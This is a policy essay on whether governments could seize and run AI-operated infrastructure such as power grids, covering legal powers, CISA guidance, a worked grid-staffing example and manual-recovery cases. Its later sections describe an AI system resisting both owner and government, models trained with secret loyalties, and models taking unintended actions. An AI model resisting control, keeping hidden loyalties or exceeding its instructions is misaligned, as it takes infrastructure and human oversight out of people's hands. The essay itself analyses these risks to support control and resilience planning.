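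American officials have no equivalent general power. A bill introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025 would create one indirectly. It would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to an Energy Department evaluation program and supply the code, training data or weights on request. A developer that deployed a model without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day.

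The ban would apply to developers that failed to take part, and the bill does not clearly let the department reject a model that did badly in the tests if its developer cooperated. The program would also have to draw up options for controlling AI that far exceeds human abilities, including nationalization. Congress would have to pass another law before the government could act on these options.

| Measure | What it can do to a developer | What it leaves out |
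|---|---|---|
| Biden's 2023 order (revoked) | Require reports on large models and computing clusters | Any power over the models themselves |
| Defense Production Act, Title I | Require priority for government work, and possibly new contract terms | Clear authority to compel retraining |
| Supply chain designation | Exclude its products from an agency's systems and contracts | Sales to other customers |
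| EU AI Act | Restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model in the EU | Purely military models and sales outside the EU |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Penalize deployment without a federal evaluation | A clear power to reject a model that does badly |

### Orders to a developer and orders to its customers

All these measures act on the company that makes a model or on the market for it, but the infrastructure that uses the model usually belongs to someone else. In early March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its staff and contractors to remove Anthropic's products from every system within 180 days. The Treasury, which presumably depended on Claude less, dropped it within about a week. Neither needed Anthropic to do anything, because each controlled the systems that used Claude.

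Suppose two water companies use the same AI model to schedule their pumps. The first runs a copy on its own servers, and the second sends each request over the internet to the developer. If regulators order the developer to suspend the model, the second company loses access immediately and needs another way to schedule its pumps. The first company's copy keeps working. The developer may have no way to reach that copy, so regulators would have to order the first company to switch it off.

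The difference also matters if regulators want a fault corrected. The developer can replace the model on its own servers, and the second company will receive the new version with its next request, but the first company has to test and install it. An order could make either water company stop using the model or run its pumps by hand, but only the developer has the skills and equipment to retrain the model. Officials who wanted the pumps to keep running on a corrected model might therefore need authority over the developer, the water company and any cloud provider between them.

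## Whether a takeover order would control an AI-operated system

In late 2026, AI mostly advises the people who run infrastructure. It performs some narrower tasks by itself, such as rerouting electricity around a fault, but there is no public evidence of a regional grid or a city water system that runs without human operators. A government that seized a power company today would still find people in the control room who could do most of the work. Taking control would be harder if the company had handed its routine decisions to AI and laid off those operators.

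### How much AI already runs

The California Independent System Operator, which manages most of the state's grid, uses AI for advice. It also oversees reliability across much of the western United States, where it receives more than 500 new requests a day to take generating equipment out of service and another 200 for transmission equipment. Each night, AI agents check the next day's requests in under eight minutes and flag anomalies. People then review the evidence and decide, according to Salah Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, which built the agents, so he has an interest in presenting them as fast and well supervised.

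Entergy Louisiana, an electric utility, has an AI system that uses smart meter data to predict which transformers will fail and can reroute power automatically. The system has reportedly prevented 536 outages, according to *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Idaho National Laboratory, a federal research center. The paper treats Entergy's system as an exception. Utilities are still cautious about fully autonomous grid optimization because a bad decision could push equipment past its physical limits.

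AI has more freedom in some other industries. Since 2018, Google has let it directly adjust the cooling in some data centers, within fixed safety limits and with ordinary automation ready to take over. Waymo's taxis drive without anyone at the wheel, but they sometimes rely on remote staff. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, many stopped in the street because the cars had sent more requests for confirmation at dark traffic lights than the staff could answer promptly. Water companies use AI to find leaks and plan pumping, but few publish how often it moves a valve without a person's approval.

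Regulators are only starting to learn how much utilities depend on AI. In September 2026 New York's Public Service Commission decided to require the state's utilities to report on their use of AI twice a year (The News International, *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use*, 2026). The utilities use it for tasks such as inspecting facilities and predicting outages (King, *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, 2026). The commission was worried about a "growing dependency" (Walton, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, 2026). An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) said most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why." Officials who took over such a utility would have the same problem and less time to solve it.

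Much of the grid worked automatically long before utilities adopted AI. A protective relay, for example, compares measurements with fixed settings and disconnects a faulty line within a fraction of a second. If a utility has kept its older automation, officials could switch off the AI without running the whole grid by hand.

### What the security agencies recommend

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies in seven countries published voluntary guidance titled *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the equipment and software that control physical processes. The agencies say that operators typically use predictive models close to the machinery and large language models, the kind behind chatbots, in business offices. Some modern controllers run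 small predictive models themselves, for tasks such as balancing loads.

The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices it. They say large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions." They also advise operators to decide in advance when to fall back on systems without AI, and to work out how to bypass or replace the AI if it fails.

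Several of these recommendations would make a takeover easier, although the agencies wrote them with accidents and hackers in mind. An operator that followed them would have a list of its AI components and of everything that relied on them. It would also have logs of what the AI did and a way to return to ordinary automation or manual control. But the guidance is voluntary, and a company under pressure to cut costs may see a second control system as a waste of money. The agencies also warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they would need during an outage.

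### The case that legal authority is enough

An AI system depends on the people or companies that own its computers, supply its electricity and run the network that carries its commands. A government can give orders to all of them. It can require the owner to hand over administrator accounts, the cloud company to suspend or copy a system, and the network operator to cut a connection. Police can enter a data center just as they can enter a steelworks.

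On this view, AI could make a seizure easier. The Roosevelt and Truman administrations could fly flags over the coal mines, but they still needed the miners to dig coal. Software does not strike or resign when the management changes. If officials obtained valid credentials, an AI system might keep running a grid for them exactly as it had for the owner. This would be a token seizure, with software in place of the loyal workforce.

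The evidence in the Anthropic litigation was that the company could not alter or shut down a copy of Claude on the military's own systems. This offers some support for the view that a government with a complete working copy would not need the developer's continued cooperation to keep using it.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue more broadly in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI is a tool people can keep under control through fairly ordinary means, such as monitoring it, restricting what it can access and building in automatic cutoffs. They expect organizations to adopt it slowly wherever mistakes are dangerous. They also expect a growing share of human work to consist of supervising AI, so the government would have people it could direct to oversee these systems. Grid operators' caution fits the prediction of slow adoption so far, though AI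 has improved quickly since the paper was published.

The weak point in practice is that existing laws may not reach everyone needed to run the system. Section 215A of the Federal Power Act, the American power for grid emergencies, does not clearly cover a separate company that supplies the AI or rents out the servers. British ministers could probably bind both under Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act. Congress could fix the American gap with a few sentences, so it is not a strong reason to think law can never be enough.

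### The case that it may not be

Officials who obtain the credentials still need someone who can decide how to use them. If the AI has made the switching decisions for ten years, the remaining employees may know how to monitor the grid but not how to restore power to a dead section in the right sequence. Supervising a system and operating it by hand are different skills, so the supervisors Narayanan and Kapoor describe would be useful to a government only if they had practiced both.

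*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) explains how people could lose control without any hostile AI. Institutions have served human interests partly because they needed human work and cooperation. If AI becomes a cheaper substitute, competition pushes each organization to use more of it, and people lose influence as they become less needed. A utility could lose its human operators this way by not replacing those who retire. Each decision would save money and seem safe because the AI had worked well so far. After enough of these decisions, the utility would have no operators left for the state to direct.

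*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts of this type for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. The objection is fair here, because a serious blackout could persuade a utility to rehire operators, and regulators could require it to keep some. But either would have to happen before the emergency in which the government needed those operators.

If the AI runs on servers in another country, officials cannot enforce a local order there, just as Dutch court orders have not been enforced against Nexperia's managers in China. Officials could cut the connection to those servers, but they would lose the services the AI provides. CISA and its partners also warn that companies based abroad may have to obey foreign governments, even against their customers' interests.

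Replacing the supplier may not solve the problem. Many companies build products on the same few models, so a government could dismiss one contractor and hire another whose product contains the same model. That would be fine in a dispute about money, but if the model itself was behaving badly, the replacement might behave badly in the same circumstances. The engineers called in to investigate might also be relying on that model.

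Fines and jail also have no direct effect on software, which has no money or freedom to lose. A fine led John L. Lewis to call his miners back to work, and jail may have helped persuade Terry Childs to give up San Francisco's passwords. With an AI-operated system, a penalty can only work on someone who can change what the software does, and there may be no such person if the developer has gone bankrupt or does not understand the fault.

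The two sides disagree more about running the infrastructure after an AI system is stopped than about stopping it. A government that owns the site and controls its power supply can usually stop software that runs in one place, but that doesn't keep hospitals supplied while the software is off. People who think the law is enough are mostly right today because utilities still have human operators and older equipment, but this will remain true only if utilities keep both.

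### When the AI accepts any authorized user

A government can take control most easily when the AI carries out commands from anyone with valid credentials. The difficulty is then administrative. Officials need the right accounts, including those that can create and delete other accounts, and a lawful way to keep the supplier's service going. Employees can help with the other administrative tasks.

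Even here, officials might misuse a system they did not understand. A command to "restore power to the north" could overload a line if the AI took it literally, or the AI could refuse it for a reason a newcomer would not recognize. It would be safer for officials to keep the existing settings at first, except those they had taken over the company to change. Germany's trustee at Gazprom Germania benefited from a workforce that knew which business could continue as usual. An AI system might give officials the same continuity, as long as its instructions did not depend on the old owner's daily approval.

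### When the AI follows an owner who resists

An owner who expected a seizure could keep a hidden administrator account, move the servers abroad, tell the AI to reject new users, or set the system to stop unless the company renewed its permission every day. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that someone could train a model to have a secret loyalty. A model secretly loyal to its owner would not need instructions from the owner after the takeover. Replacing every password would not remove the loyalty, because it would be part of the model.

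Penalties still have some force in this case because there is a person to punish. A court could fine the owner, freeze the company's assets or jail an executive for contempt. These measures work best against people who live in the country and can reverse what they have done. They take days or weeks, but there may be only minutes to prevent a grid failure.

The government would also have to decide how quickly to lock the owner out. A delay would give the owner time to interfere, but cutting every remote connection at once might disable a service the government needed, as happened when Venezuela blocked INTESA's access in 2002. Officials could decide well only if they already had a list of the connections and knew what each one did.

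### When the AI resists both

If an AI system worked against both its owner and the government, the owner would probably want to help the government. They could pool their legal rights, passwords and engineers. But the methods governments have used to overcome reluctant owners would be irrelevant. Regaining control would depend on whether the equipment accepted commands from sources other than the AI and whether the AI could operate from anywhere else.

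No AI system is known to have taken control of public infrastructure in this way, but there is milder evidence that AI does not always stay within its instructions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described cases in which the company's models took unintended actions on real websites, with minimal effect on the outside world.

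Gruetzemacher (2026) points out that most work on AI safety concerns prevention, and very little concerns what to do once a system is outside human control. He divides that task into response (containing the system and ending the threat) and resilience (having infrastructure and institutions that can withstand the damage). A takeover order could help with containment by making cloud companies and network operators act together, but it could not create resilience once the emergency had begun.

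*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), from the research organization RAND, recommends that governments and developers build strong safety cultures and design systems to be secure from the start. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), also published by RAND, argues that damaging AI incidents may become persistent as companies give AI agents more to do. If so, a utility should expect to lose its AI from time to time, much as it expects storms, and a reserve control system would be useful far more often than a takeover power.

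### A hypothetical grid seizure

Suppose a private company runs a regional grid with 300 substations, the sites where switches and transformers direct electricity and change its voltage. An AI system decides which switches to open and close. The company stops following the grid regulator's instructions, and the legislature passes a law allowing the government to take possession of the grid. The figures in this example are invented.

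Legal authority is the simplest part of the five-part test. The law lets officials give orders to the grid company, its staff, the AI supplier and the company that hosts the servers. Physical access is also straightforward. By the evening the police have opened the control center, and the field crews have the keys to the substations. Login access is less certain. The grid company hands over its own accounts, but the supplier holds another set and says its engineers need two days to transfer them.

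Officials do not trust the AI in the meantime, so they consider switching it off and having people operate each substation on the spot. The company and its neighbors can provide 200 workers with training in high-voltage switching. One person working a 40-hour week covers less than a quarter of the week's 168 hours:

168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 people

With leave, sickness and training, the government needs about five people to keep one post occupied day and night.

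200 ÷ 5 = 40 substations

40 ÷ 300 = 13 percent

The government would need 1,500 people to staff every substation, and it has 200. If everyone worked 12 hours a day without a day off, two people could cover a post, so those 200 could staff 100 substations, or 33 percent. Officials could not keep this up for more than a few days, because tired people make mistakes with high-voltage switches.

The 13 percent figure measures the share of the grid that officials could adjust immediately. It does not mean that 87 percent of customers would lose power, because most real substations have no permanent staff and a closed switch stays closed until somebody or something opens it. The 40 most important sites might also serve far more than 13 percent of customers. Adjusting only those sites might be enough on a mild day, but in a storm, faults would appear at unstaffed sites and remain until a crew arrived.

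The outcome changes if the company has kept simpler remote-control software that shows the state of each switch and lets a person operate it from the control center. Suppose four desks can supervise the whole region, each handling 75 substations. Staffing the desks around the clock takes 20 people, which leaves 180 for repairs and inspections. The workforce can then operate every substation, rather than only the 13 percent it could staff on site.

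| Way of operating without the AI | Substations with remote control | Substations with staff on site | Total under immediate control |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand only | 0 | 40 | 40 of 300 (13 percent) |
| Simple remote control at every site | 300 | 0 | 300 of 300 (100 percent) |
| Simple remote control at 240 sites | 240 | 36 | 276 of 300 (92 percent) |

The last row allows for older or damaged equipment at 60 substations. The control center still takes 20 people, and the other 180 can staff 36 of those 60 sites. Staffing all 36 leaves nobody free for repairs, so a sensible manager would staff fewer sites and send the other workers out in crews.

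A takeover could still be harder than expected if engineers don't know how the AI set up the grid. Over several years, the AI may have changed hundreds of relay settings to suit the way it ran the grid, and those settings might be unsafe for a person working more slowly with less information. If the company recorded each change, engineers could restore settings that people had used before. Otherwise, they would have to check the substations one at a time, starting with the most dangerous.

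The last part of the test is whether officials can stop the AI and keep the electricity flowing. With working remote control, they can take over one district from the AI, watch it for a few hours, then move on to the next. Without it, they would be better off leaving the AI in charge until they had the supplier's accounts, unless it was already doing serious harm. The government has the same legal rights and the same 200 workers in every row of the table, so the difference comes entirely from whether the company bought the necessary software years earlier.

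If the AI accepts any authorized user, officials might not need to remove the supplier's access or use the remote-control software. If it follows the owner, officials need to remove the supplier's access before relying on it. If it resists everyone, the remote-control software helps only if the software has separate accounts and connections, because otherwise the AI could interfere with it as easily as with the normal system.

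### What happened when people went back to manual control

Three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine had to restore power without their remote controls on December 23, 2015. Hackers had entered their control systems and opened switches at about 30 substations, cutting off roughly 225,000 customers. The hackers also wiped computers and damaged the devices that linked substations to the control centers, so operators could not close the switches remotely. Crews drove to the substations and closed the switches by hand, and power was back within about six hours.

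This impressive recovery supports the view that a grid can survive without its usual controls. But the companies had crews who knew the sites and had recently done such work, and the number of substations was manageable. At the staffing rate in the example, 150 people could have staffed 30 sites around the clock, but 300 sites would need 1,500 people. The companies also restored supply much faster than normal operations, and their control centers were still not fully working more than two months later. Over such a period, a government would need relief shifts as well as a good crew.

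Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminum company with 35,000 employees, had a longer test. On March 19, 2019, ransomware spread through its network and affected about 22,000 computers at 170 sites in 40 countries. The company refused to pay the ransom, isolated its plants, switched machinery to manual control and worked from paper. Some retired employees came back to show their former colleagues how the plants had run before computers.

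Norsk Hydro's smelters, where aluminum has to stay molten, kept producing at close to normal rates with more manual work. The division that shapes aluminum into parts for customers relied more on digital order information and ran at about half capacity in the first week. The company estimated that the attack cost it 550 million to 650 million kroner (roughly $65 million to $75 million) in the first half of the year.

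Norsk Hydro's retired workers are probably the most useful detail for a government planning a takeover. They could help because their knowledge was only a few years out of date and the machines still had their old controls. A plant built around AI might never have been run manually, in which case no retired workers would know how to do it. Norsk Hydro could also delay some orders, but a grid operator has to match supply to demand every second.

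In both the Ukrainian and Norwegian recoveries, the owner, the staff and the government wanted the same thing, so nobody had to work out whether an engineer was still taking instructions from the former management. The recoveries are good evidence that manual operation is possible, but it would probably begin more slowly after a hostile seizure.

### What a government would need before giving the order

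A government that wanted this power to work would have to prepare well before an emergency, most easily by writing the requirements into operating licenses. Companies would then know the cost when they chose their equipment. The public would pay some of that cost through higher bills, so regulators should set the strictest requirements for systems that people cannot do without for even a few hours.

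Credentials are the cheapest item to prepare. A company could place them in escrow with an independent custodian, who would release them only under agreed conditions. The package should include the administrator accounts, encryption keys, network diagrams, recent settings and a copy of the software. Someone should test it every few months because passwords expire.

Escrow would also attract thieves, since the passwords for an entire grid would be far more valuable than the ones San Francisco's prosecutors exposed by accident. Keeping the passwords offline and splitting them between two custodians would reduce the risk. Escrow would not help much with a product that runs only on its supplier's computers, such as OATI's agents, which run solely in OATI's own data centers, according to Khuhro. For anything essential, the operator would need either a contract that let it run a copy itself or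 a fallback that did not use the product. CISA and its partners suggest asking suppliers whether their systems can work on site without constant internet access.

Staff cost more, because the company has to pay people for skills it hopes not to use. It could rotate its supervisors through manual switching work and keep a list of recent retirees who would return for a fee. The regulator should count only people who have operated that system within the past year or so. In the hypothetical grid, 200 qualified workers were enough with simple remote control but far too few without it, so the regulator could let companies choose between more staff and better fallback equipment.

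Drills would show whether the staff and equipment were good enough to run the system without the AI. RAND runs exercises in which participants play the senior members of the US National Security Council and recommend a response to an AI crisis. These exercises can show who would give the order and what they would argue about, but not equipment faults such as a switch that has rusted shut. To find those, a utility has to turn off the AI in one district on a mild day and let people run the system there, first for a shift and later for several days. Some customers might lose power. A company could limit this risk by keeping the AI ready to resume, and regulators could agree in advance not to fine it for a short outage during an approved drill. Officials who hold a step-in power like Australia's should also take part, so that they know the engineers and the control room before they have to step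 in.

Operators can also restrict what the AI can do. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) recommends paying attention to where a system is deployed and what tools and permissions it has. A grid company could let its AI adjust voltage within a narrow range but require a person to approve any change to the protective relays. It could also prevent the AI from creating accounts or changing its own access. Each restriction slows operations somewhat but leaves officials with less to undo.

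Finally, someone must be able to shut off the AI without its cooperation and without shutting off the electricity. The safest arrangement would be a physical switch that blocks the AI's commands and hands control to older automation on a separate network. An attacker or a nervous official could misuse the switch, so it should require two people and leave the equipment at its last safe settings. The government should also have evidence from a recent drill that the older automation works, because otherwise using the switch could cause a blackout.
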